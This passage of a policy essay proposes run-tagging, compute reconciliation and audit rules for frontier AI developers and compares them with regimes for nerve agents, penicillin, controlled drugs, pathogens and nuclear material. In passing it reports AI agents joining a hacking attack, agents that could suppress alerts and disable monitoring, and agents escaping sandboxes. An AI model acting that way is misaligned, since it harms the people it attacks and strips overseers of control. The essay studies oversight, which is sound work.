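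OpenAI and Anthropic also fund their evaluators differently. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic will directly pay its first named evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. A rule could adopt that condition.

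Small teams can cover only part of a frontier developer's work, but even one person can achieve a good deal with a narrow target. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is right if an audit means reading everything. But METR reports that one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several weaknesses that were new to the company.

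### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer carried out 10,000 runs in a quarter, 400 of them in the channel. The auditor first gets the top hashes from the regulator and checks that the log still matches them.

The auditor then matches the tags to the approvals. Software can do this for all 10,000 runs, so she doesn't need to sample. It lists approvals that had expired, reviewers from the requester's own team, checkpoints with no recorded parent and jobs whose permissions did not fit their stated purpose. Most of these are clerical mistakes, but she should look more closely at a team that makes the same one forty times.

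Next, the auditor must match the processor-hours used to the declared runs. She must do this before sampling, because she cannot sample a run that is missing from the list. If 2% of the processor-hours have no declared run, she first asks about the machines that were used for those hours.

She must then choose for herself which runs to open. For each one, she reads the tag, the task files and part of the transcripts, and finds out where the final checkpoint went. If each review takes four hours, reviewing 300 runs takes 1,200 hours, or six weeks for a team of five. A team of embedded evaluators could do that but would have little time for anything else.

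The auditor should interview staff after reading the records, when she knows what to ask. She would want to speak to the researcher named on a doubtful tag, the reviewer who approved it and the engineer who was on call, without a manager in the room. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI would be a poor model for these interviews. According to thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An auditor should look for confirmation, but the company should not be able to block a finding by refusing to confirm it.

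The report should list the false tags, the unexplained compute and the checks the auditor could not carry out. Khan's remedy for excessive redaction would work here too. The regulator would receive the full report in confidence, and someone other than the developer would settle disputes over what to remove from the public version.

### How many runs to check

If a share p of all runs carry false tags, and the auditor opens n runs at random, the chance that she finds at least one false tag is

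1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with false tags | Runs checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 95% |

A sample of 300 runs is therefore likely to detect widespread carelessness but very unlikely to detect a single hidden run. As a rule of thumb, an auditor must check about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, where p is the share of runs that break the rules. If that share is one in 10,000, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 runs, which is more than the example developer carries out in a quarter.

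The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false tag she opens. If 1% of tags are false and she recognises only half of those she opens, 300 checks give her a 78% chance of catching at least one, and she needs about 600 to get back to 95%.

The remedy is to check all of the largest runs and sample the rest. Suppose the 50 largest runs used most of the compute. The auditor can open all 50 and draw the other 250 from the remaining 9,950. She is then certain to check any very large run with a false tag, instead of having a 3% chance of doing so. She loses little, because 250 checks still have a 92% chance of finding a false tag among the smaller runs if 1% of their tags are false.

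For the smaller runs, she can draw processor-hours at random instead of runs, and inspect the run that used each one. A run's chance of selection then grows with its size. The ten-day cyber run described earlier used 122,880 of the 72 million processor-hours the example cluster delivers in a month. If she draws 300 of those hours, she has a 40% chance of selecting that run.

Size is an imperfect guide to danger, so the auditor should also inspect every run whose tag was changed to a less dangerous class after approval, and a larger share of the runs that start from checkpoints whose lineage includes cyber or biological training.

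### Fines and expected cost

A company that considers only money compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Suppose a developer would save $2 million by tagging a cyber run as office work instead of waiting for space in the channel.

California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The expected penalty is $30,000 if the chance of detection is 3% and $400,000 if it is 40%, so the false tag, which gains $2 million, is profitable in both cases. To remove the gain, the fine would have to be about $67 million at a 3% chance of detection but $5 million at 40%, so better audits allow much smaller fines.

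The $1 million maximum penalty is also small relative to the revenue of the companies it applies to. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum is 0.2% of that. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

Daily fines grow with the length of the violation. A federal discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If a false tag stood for 90 days, the maximum fine would be $90 million. At that maximum, a 3% chance of detection would make the expected penalty $2.7 million. If the fines stop accruing once the developer corrects the tag, the developer also has a reason to correct it early.

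A statute that sets penalties per violation has to define a violation, because the total penalty depends on how many violations a court counts. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July attack, filed on 16 November, shows the problem. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's (2026) *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as one violation, the total would be $1.75 million. A count based on users of OpenAI's products could produce a much higher total.

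The state's other demands may matter more. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from practices the state considers risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

### Suspension and personal liability

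Suspending runs costs a developer more than most fines. If an hour on one accelerator is worth $2, the developer loses $4.8 million each day the example cluster of 100,000 accelerators stands idle, and an 11-day stop like OpenAI's in September would cost about $53 million. The developer also falls behind its rivals during the suspension.

Suspension is appropriate when a developer cannot account for its compute or has lost control of a model, because it stops the danger as well as punishing the company. It would be far too harsh a penalty for a late approval. It can also do harm by interrupting safety tests, so an order should name the runs or models it covers. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

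A fine on a company for a false tag falls on its shareholders, who did not write it, whereas personal liability falls on the people who make the decisions. ARI would have each developer name an officer responsible for its framework, and a rule could require that officer to sign a statement each quarter that the log is complete. The penalty should apply only to someone who knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out, because otherwise sensible people would refuse the job.

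Liability for the researcher named on each tag is riskier, because a company could blame her for her managers' decisions. It would also affect interviews, because employees, unlike corporations, have a right under US law to refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination.

### Protection for people who report

Staff who know about a hidden run may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. In October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of three employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said all three had violated its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties.

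SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against covered employees who report them to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

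The whistleblower protection would leave two gaps if applied to a rule on tags and logs. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a cluster engineer who notices a false tag may not be covered. It also doesn't include outside evaluators among the people who may receive a report. A new rule could protect anyone who works on the runs, including contractors, and allow them to report to the auditor. It could still let a company discipline someone who gives model weights to a journalist.

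### Punishing false entries without punishing honest ones

Penalties meant to protect the log can make it less accurate. If a company pays a $1 million fine each time it logs an agent leaving the sandbox, its researchers will learn to record escapes as network faults.

A simple comparison shows how far the penalties must differ. Let L be the penalty for a breach that the developer records, U the penalty for one that it hides, and q the chance that a hidden breach comes to light. Recording it is the cheaper choice only if

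L < q × U.

If one in ten hidden breaches is discovered, the penalty for a recorded breach has to be less than a tenth of the penalty for a hidden one. When detection is weak, the penalty for a recorded breach has to be close to zero.

For reports on automated research, ARI proposes a rule that truthful disclosure is not itself an offence. Such a rule would address part of this problem, but it does not settle how to treat the conduct that the entry reveals. In California's suit against OpenAI, according to the Associated Press, the attorney general cites the company's own report in October that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state has good reason to use the best evidence available, and its complaint also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. However, seeing the report used this way may lead a rival's lawyers to advise their client to publish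 less.

Complete immunity would go too far, since a developer could then run dangerous work outside the channel, log it accurately and pay nothing. A workable compromise would impose no fine for an agent's unexpected breach if the developer logged it at the time, reported it within the deadline and repaired the cause. The full penalty would still apply to deliberate evasion, repeated breaches with the same cause, and log entries deliberately falsified or omitted. Auditors should also investigate further when a busy channel has no recorded near-misses.

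### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. An official who wants to inspect a company's records normally needs a warrant, the company's consent or an order that the company can challenge before complying.

The Supreme Court has made an exception for closely regulated industries, on the reasoning that anyone who enters such a business already expects inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn yard that dismantled cars and found stolen vehicles. They had no warrant, but a state statute allowed the inspection. The Court upheld it and set three conditions for warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses:

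1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme.
3. The statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It has to tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and limit the discretion of inspectors over time, place and scope.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand, and a hotel keeper who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the inspection provision by five votes to four because hotel keepers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car dismantling. It declined to add hotels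 because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare.

The risk-based argument for warrantless inspections is stronger for frontier AI than for hotels, especially after July. The argument from regulatory history is weaker, because firearms dealers and mines were already heavily regulated when the Court allowed such inspections, whereas US regulation of frontier AI is recent and limited. A statute creating a detailed licensing and inspection scheme could strengthen the case, but a legislature that relied on *Burger* alone would be taking a considerable risk.

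*Patel* leaves the government some legally safer options. The hotels did not challenge the duty to keep records, so the ruling did not affect it. The government may also subpoena records if the company can ask a judge to review the demand before facing a penalty. For in-person inspections, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) allows a warrant based on a general inspection plan drawn from neutral sources, even without suspicion of the particular business. A random selection of sites or runs should fit that description well.

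These routes delay the inspector by a few days and give the developer warning. This matters little for the log if the developer has already lodged its hashes, because it cannot rewrite the entries while a judge considers the objection. Surprise matters more when an inspector wants to count machines or test the channel's network, so a rule should include a warrant procedure for those visits.

The Fourth Amendment may still apply when private auditors carry out the inspections. If a statute requires a company to admit auditors and they report their findings to the government, a court could treat them as government agents. The statute should therefore give the company the same opportunity to object to an auditor's demand as to a government inspector's.

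### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Run logs contain information valuable to competitors, such as training methods and failed experiments. Reuters reports that the companies fear embedded evaluators could take such knowledge to rivals. Measures under discussion include having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Having staff watch would make frank interviews almost impossible, but a temporary bar on working at two companies seems reasonable.

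The fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, a clean room (a controlled place where auditors can read material but not copy it) and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can read.

US law does not let a company refuse an inspection merely because its records contain trade secrets, but it restricts what officials can do with those secrets afterwards. Federal freedom-of-information law exempts confidential commercial information from mandatory disclosure, and an official who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes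 data it promised to keep confidential. A company has a much weaker claim if the law openly permitted publication when it submitted the data. The statute should therefore state from the start which parts of an audit report will become public.

Developers could also argue that requiring them to write tags and reports compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Courts more readily accept requirements to disclose plain facts in commercial settings. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), however, a federal appeals court in California blocked a requirement that online businesses report on how their services might harm children, because it made them give opinions on a contested subject. The court ruled this way even though the reports went to the state instead of the public.

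On this reasoning, requiring a log is less open to legal challenge than requiring a written assessment of catastrophic risk, because processor-hours, tool permissions and start times are facts. The risk class on a tag is closer to an opinion, but the rule can define it by facts, such as whether the run used exploit code or had its safeguards switched off.

### What compliance would cost, and for whom

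No developer has yet worked under the full rule, so there is little evidence of what it would cost. OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring is one of the few figures from practice.

Public budgets give a rough idea of what the audits might cost. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. CAISI would not spend all of that on examining five developers, but if it did, the cost would be $20 million a year for each. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months for all its work.

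The burden on smaller developers depends mostly on where the threshold is set. If an audit costs $5 million a year regardless of company size, it takes 1% of revenue from a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% from one with $50 billion. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal as a tollbooth for startups trying to reach the frontier, and asks who will pay.

ARI proposes covering only developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This would exempt most startups and universities. But, like Anthropic's financial thresholds, it would also exempt a small company that trains a powerful open model on cyber attacks.

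Such a company could have lighter duties instead of being exempt. It would tag and log its few high-risk runs, submit the hashes and accept an occasional publicly funded examination. It could rent a channel from a cloud provider instead of building one. The largest developers would pay for frequent audits through a fee to the regulator. Companies that only use another company's model, without training it or switching off its safeguards, should have no duties under the rule.

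## Comparison with rules for chemicals, medicines, pathogens and nuclear material

Governments have long required factories, laboratories and other governments to separate certain dangerous work from other work and account for it. Some of these rules are about fifty years old, so their failures are also documented.

### One facility for nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets member states make small amounts of the chemicals on Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous ones, such as the nerve agent sarin. A state may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection (testing gas masks, for example) and may hold no more than one tonne in total. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, normally requires the state to make them at a single small-scale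 facility that the state has approved.

The treaty also limits the equipment. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can measure a vessel on a first visit, but needs records or instruments to find out what people made in it.

One other approved facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Further approved facilities may each make between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for those purposes does not have to declare its work or admit inspectors.

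The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections and may leave instruments on site. A state must send it the location, equipment list and diagrams of a new facility 180 days before work begins. Each year the state reports what the facility made, used, stored and moved, including the largest quantity stored at any time, and forecasts the next year's production.

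The list of chemicals has been a weak point. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents, and one of the chemists disclosed the programme in the early 1990s. The agents were still not on Schedule 1 when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) confirms that member states first changed the list in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, but the Schedule 1 limits and declaration requirements did not apply to a plant that made one. A state with a secret stock would probably not have declared it anyway, so the outdated list was at most part of the problem.

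Once the list had changed, OPCW (2020) told member states to apply the existing declaration rules to the new chemicals, so nobody had to negotiate new rules. A rule for AI could work the same way, with stable duties and a list that an agency can extend.

The limits on equipment and quantity are less useful for AI. Suppose a regulator capped the channel at 2,000 processors, each sustaining 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. A developer would need almost five months to use 10²⁵ FLOP there, so it could hardly train a large model from scratch. But the ten-day cyber run needs only 512 processors, because it starts from a finished model. A small channel therefore doesn't limit how dangerous a model can become in the way that small vessels limit how much nerve agent a state can make. Exempting small runs, as the 100-gram rule exempts small quantities, would leave out some of the runs that most need logging.

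### Penicillin and the traces it leaves

A few people react so severely to penicillin that a trace of it in another medicine could kill them. US rules in the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* therefore require companies to make penicillin in facilities separate from those for other human medicines, with completely separate air handling. This requirement applies to any quantity of penicillin. If another drug may reasonably have been exposed, a companion rule, *Penicillin contamination*, requires the manufacturer to test it for penicillin.

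The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets "separate facilities" with some flexibility. FDA's *Manufacturing Considerations Penicillin or Cephalosporin Animal Drugs* describes the requirement as a physically separated production line. It also allows makers of animal medicines to produce penicillin in the same facility as other animal drugs. The required degree of separation therefore depends partly on who might take a contaminated product.

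A quality control unit inside the factory reviews the production records and can reject a batch, and FDA inspectors check the factory. In February 2019 they visited the Turkish manufacturer Deva Holding, which made penicillin in a building next to one where it made capsules of another drug for the US market. FDA's *Deva Holding AS* (2019), a warning letter, lists about 103 penicillin detections outside the penicillin areas in 2017, 44 in 2018 and 9 in the first half of 2019. Five were at the staff entrance to the capsule building. Others were in dining areas shared by workers from the penicillin and non-penicillin areas, and one employee returned from a break in one of these dining areas with a stain on her clothing that tested positive for penicillin.

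Deva had looked for penicillin regularly, but never inside the capsule production area. After the inspection, it tested stored samples from every US batch and found no penicillin. The FDA rejected the result because the test could not detect low enough levels, and asked for a method that could detect 0.2 parts per billion. Deva recalled all the capsules.

Brennan (2016), in *FDA Warns GSK's UK Site for Contamination in API Manufacturing*, reports that GlaxoSmithKline's site in Worthing, England, also had such detections: about 69 in 2012, 72 in 2013, 30 in 2014 and 16 in the first half of 2015. At both Deva and GlaxoSmithKline, penicillin got out of the separate areas set up for it.

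A rule for AI could borrow the duty to test anything that might have been exposed. If a model's lineage includes cyber training, the developer would test the model for cyber abilities before using it elsewhere. Deva's experience suggests that the rule must also specify how sensitive the test has to be, since a weak test finds nothing even in a dangerous model. To demonstrate a test's sensitivity, a developer could train a known ability into a copy of the model, hide that ability and show that the test finds it.

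The drug rules also have a counterpart to tags. Manufacturers must give each lot of ingredients a distinctive code and mark it as quarantined, approved or rejected. Each checkpoint could carry one of the same three labels, starting as "quarantined" until somebody has tested it.

Penicillin contaminates only buildings where it has been handled, but a model may learn to break into computers from ordinary training on code, without any contact with the channel. This is an important limit to the comparison, and it means developers also need to test models with clean lineages.

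### Separate records for controlled drugs

US law ranks drugs of abuse in five schedules. Schedule I covers drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and Schedule II covers the most dangerous prescription drugs, such as fentanyl. Under the eCFR's *Records and Reports of Registrants*, pharmacies, manufacturers and distributors must keep their records of drugs in these two schedules separate from all their other records. Records for Schedules III to V may stay in the ordinary files if the information is readily retrievable. Registrants must keep the records for at least two years, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) may inspect and copy them.

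A pharmacy can make a paper prescription for a less dangerous, lower-schedule drug easy to find by stamping it with a red letter C at least an inch high. It can skip the stamp if its computer can search prescriptions by number, prescriber, patient, drug and date. Records for Schedule I and II drugs must still be kept separate. A rule for AI could similarly require only a searchable tag for some runs and a separate file for the records of others.

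Registrants must keep a complete record of what they receive and hand over, but the eCFR's *General requirements for continuing records* does not require them to maintain a running total of their stock. They must count it at least every two years, and also on the day the government adds a drug to the schedules. AI developers should have a similar duty, because models trained before a change in the list of high-risk activities can still be dangerous afterwards. On the day a regulator adds a class of activity to the list, each developer would record every checkpoint it already holds from such work.

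The opioid epidemic showed the limits of record-keeping. Distributors report their sales of the main opioids to the DEA. Over two years in the 2000s, they shipped nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. These shipments were reported, but nobody stopped them in time. A regulator that collects AI logs therefore also needs staff or software to look for implausible totals, and a duty to act on the findings.

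### Registered rooms for pathogens

The select agent rules cover germs and toxins that could seriously threaten public health, such as anthrax. With some exemptions, the eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers one to have a certificate of registration. Registered laboratories may give access only to people whom the government has approved after a security check.

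Laboratories that handle select agents keep records mainly about people and places. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires them to record the name of everyone who enters an area with select agents, the name of any escort, and the date and time of entry. For toxins, they must also record the building, room and freezer where the toxin is stored, who removed it and how much, and who returned it. Inspectors from the health and agriculture departments visit the laboratories.

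In July 2014, staff clearing out a cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Two of them contained live virus. No inventory had listed them, although international agreements allow only two laboratories to keep smallpox. The following year, a private laboratory discovered live anthrax in a sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah. Dugway had been sending out live spores for more than ten years because its staff believed radiation had killed them.

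OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint in July 2026 much as the NIH campus overlooked its vials. In both cases the remedy is a full inventory, which software can compile far more easily than people can search freezers. In the anthrax case, Dugway released material on the assumption that a treatment had made it harmless. A developer may make the same mistake if it removes a model's tag after retraining the model to refuse cyber requests.

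*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites the select agent programme as a precedent for a national register of advanced AI models. Developers would enter a model's size, training compute, data and test results, and update the entry twice a year. But they would have to register a model only before deploying it publicly, and could limit the details to the most capable members of each model family. The duty to register select agents starts with possession. That rule would suit internal models better, because a register that covered models only from public deployment would have had no entry for the research model behind most of July's agents.

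### The new policy on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a germ new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. In July 2026 the US government replaced its 2024 policy on this research with one that bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research (United States Government, 2026). Research falls under the ban if it could seriously harm society and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, which include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct germ.

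The earlier approach relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that the new policy can apply to any biological agent. A definition based on outcomes does not go out of date as Schedule 1 did, but it is harder to apply. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary, calls the policy a single, clear standard. But Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control, says in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), carried by the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

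An AI rule that covered any run with "a substantial risk" of a dangerous ability would have the same problem. The rule could define its purpose by outcomes and include a list of activities so that researchers know what to do day to day.

The checking procedure is more promising. Each lead scientist must state in writing whether the planned work is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. A scientist who answers yes prepares a risk assessment with a review committee at her institution. If a funding agency wants to support the project, a single independent federal body reviews it, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year.

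At the full 25% audit rate, a scientist who gives one false "no" has a one in four chance of an audit, and one who gives five has a 76% chance of at least one (1 − 0.75⁵). An auditor who opens 300 of an AI developer's 10,000 runs checks 3%. Regulators could review a quarter of the cases in which a researcher considered a high-risk tag and decided against it, though they could hardly review a quarter of all computing jobs.

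The policy also covers work that unexpectedly becomes dangerous. A scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and the penalty for failing to "recognize and report" it can include up to five years without federal life sciences funding. Most reporting deadlines for AI incidents don't penalise a developer for failing to look for them, so a duty to recognise incidents would give developers a reason to look.

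Self-reporting has failed before in pathogen research. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance had not promptly reported an experiment in which mice infected with a modified bat coronavirus became sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this. The disagreement shows that funders have difficulty enforcing a reporting condition when they depend on the grantee's progress reports.

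The new system is not yet complete. Agencies have 180 days from 20 July, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance. The policy's 120-day deadline is for publishing a list of foreign institutions and people of concern, although Mondaq reports it as the deadline for the guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place.

The main US policy on hazardous biology has two gaps that matter for AI. Its ban covers federally funded work, and the policy states that Congress would have to act to stop privately funded research. AI companies pay for their own training, so a condition on federal grants would hardly affect them. Unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, the policy also exempts purely computational research, even if the software designs new organisms, so it does not cover training a model on hazardous biological data. The White House will convene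 a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards rely on the fact that plutonium that enters a plant must either leave it or still be there, apart from a little radioactive decay. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas, zones in which it can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the operator's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. Possessing the material triggers the duty to account for it, although states can ask for exemptions for small amounts.

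For each area and period, the inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 40.0 kilograms of plutonium, receives 25.0 and ships 22.0. It should have 43.0 kilograms left, but the staff measure 42.6.

MUF = 40.0 + 25.0 − 22.0 − 42.6 = 0.4 kg

The missing 0.4 kilograms may be due to theft or measurement error. If each of the four figures has an independent standard error of 0.1 kilograms, the standard error of the result is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2 kilograms. The gap is twice that. Measurement error alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one year in 20, so an inspector would ask questions but would not have enough evidence to accuse anyone.

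Nuclear material accounting becomes less able to detect missing material as plants get larger. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with an overall error of 1% has a standard error of 80 kilograms, ten times the amount from which the IAEA assumes someone might make a bomb.

In January 2003 Japanese authorities announced that 206 kilograms of plutonium were missing from the roughly 6,900 kilograms that the Tokai reprocessing plant had handled since 1977. Three months later they reduced the figure to 59 kilograms, attributing most of the difference to plutonium in the waste, radioactive decay and poor estimates of how much had arrived. The IAEA did not find that anyone had diverted any plutonium, but it had taken a quarter of a century to produce an account that the operator could defend.

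Compute reconciliation has the same structure, and large clusters have the same weakness, because a small percentage error can hide a whole training run. Inspectors can reweigh a plutonium stock if the balance looks wrong, but they cannot remeasure computing that has already happened. If they did not measure it at the time, they have to rely on records, so meters and sealed logs have to be in place before the work starts.

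### How India separated its civil and military reactors

Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, so inspectors can check all their nuclear material. India never joined the treaty and has nuclear weapons. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India described the test as a peaceful explosion, and the reactor had no inspectors to check how India used the plutonium.

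In 2006, in return for access to foreign nuclear fuel and technology, India agreed to separate its civil nuclear facilities from the rest of its programme. It had 22 power reactors operating or under construction, and offered to place 14 of them under permanent IAEA safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. India itself decided which facilities were civil, and could exclude one merely because it stood inside a larger site of strategic importance.

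Nuclear safeguards apply to material as well as buildings. If a reactor burns inspected uranium, the plutonium that forms in the fuel is also subject to inspection, which is a physical form of lineage tracking. India also offered to allow inspection of one reprocessing plant in "campaign mode", meaning only while the plant handled safeguarded fuel. A developer that uses its channel's machines for ordinary work between dangerous runs would similarly need a check at each changeover.

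Critics of the deal objected that imported uranium for the civil reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. The civil side could then indirectly supply the military one even if the two were formally separate. An AI company could similarly move ordinary work to rented machines and use the freed capacity on its own machines for undeclared work. An audit of only the declared part would find nothing wrong. A rule on AI must therefore make the developer account for all its large clusters, including those it describes as harmless, and let someone else challenge its classification.

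### Copies, residue and large buildings

One objection to all these comparisons is that chemicals, germs and plutonium are physical things, while a model is a file. If a plant ships one of its five kilograms of plutonium, its inventory falls to four, but a developer whose model is copied still has the original, so an inventory check would not reveal the copying. The 400-gigabyte example model fits on a portable drive. Deva could recall its capsules, but nobody can reliably recall a model once strangers have copied it.

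Computing also leaves no physical residue. Inspectors can wipe a surface in a nuclear plant and find particles from work done years earlier, and penicillin turned up in Deva's dining rooms after the workers had left. A processor that trained a cyber model last month looks like any other. The evidence is in scheduler records, electricity bills and the model itself, and the developer controls most of it.

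Belfield replies that frontier training is still physical, because it needs huge, expensive and visible infrastructure. By his figures, each kind of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. In 2024 he estimated that a government could concentrate on five to ten companies, and that the largest training run of 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Such a site would be hard to hide, and the electricity company would have its own records of the power it supplied.

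This answer works well for large training runs but poorly for small ones. A run on 512 modern processors needs less than a megawatt, several thousand times less than Belfield's site, and many ordinary data centres could supply that much power. Belfield concedes that his case would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for concentrated computing. Developers can already reduce that need substantially, as with the example model's student, which needed about a tenth of the EU threshold.

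Inspectors can visit a large site regularly without learning everything it is used for. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran parts of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors regularly visited other buildings. The accounts for the declared material showed no sign of the programme. The IAEA afterwards sought wider powers, including access to undeclared places. Similarly, counting the AI chips at a data centre would not show what they were being used for.

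Belfield is right about compute, which an inspector can count and a developer cannot copy, but the objection holds for models. Regulators can therefore use methods from nuclear accounting to track machine time, but the pathogen rules are a better guide for weights. A few bacteria can grow into a large culture, so a laboratory cannot rely on weighing its stock to prove that none has left, and it also controls who enters the room and what they take out.

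Software is also easier to regulate than physical materials in some ways. A scheduler can check a job's tag, while a reaction vessel can't check what a chemist pours into it. A fingerprint can also identify an unchanged model without the measurement error that complicated nuclear material accounting at Tokai.

| Regime | Separation | Trigger | Records | Who checks | Known failure | Value for an AI rule |
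|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Normally one small facility per state, with limits on vessels | Listed chemical; lighter or no duties for small amounts | Yearly production, use, stocks and forecasts | OPCW | Novichoks missing from the list until 2019 | Advance notice and an extendable list; quantity limits transfer poorly |
| Penicillin | Separate facilities and air handling | The product, in any amount | Production records and contamination tests | Company quality unit, FDA | Deva: penicillin in shared dining areas | Sensitive tests of exposed models; but abilities can also arise outside the channel |
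| Controlled drugs | Separate records for Schedules I and II | The drug's schedule | Receipts, sales and a count every two years | DEA | Millions of reported pills sent to one small town | Search tags and a count when the list changes; records need readers |
| Select agents | Registered areas, approved people | Possession of a listed agent or toxin | Entries, storage places, movements | Federal inspectors | Forgotten smallpox; live anthrax sent out as dead | Best model for weights, though files are far easier to copy |
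| Gain-of-function research | Funding ban; outside review of doubtful cases | Seven dangerous outcomes | Written statements and risk assessments | Institution, funder, independent body | Dispute over EcoHealth's late report | Audits of "no" answers; a funding ban would barely affect AI companies |
| Nuclear material | Material balance areas | Possession of nuclear material | Stocks, receipts and shipments | IAEA | 206 kg discrepancy at Tokai | Works for machine time; cannot track copies of a model |
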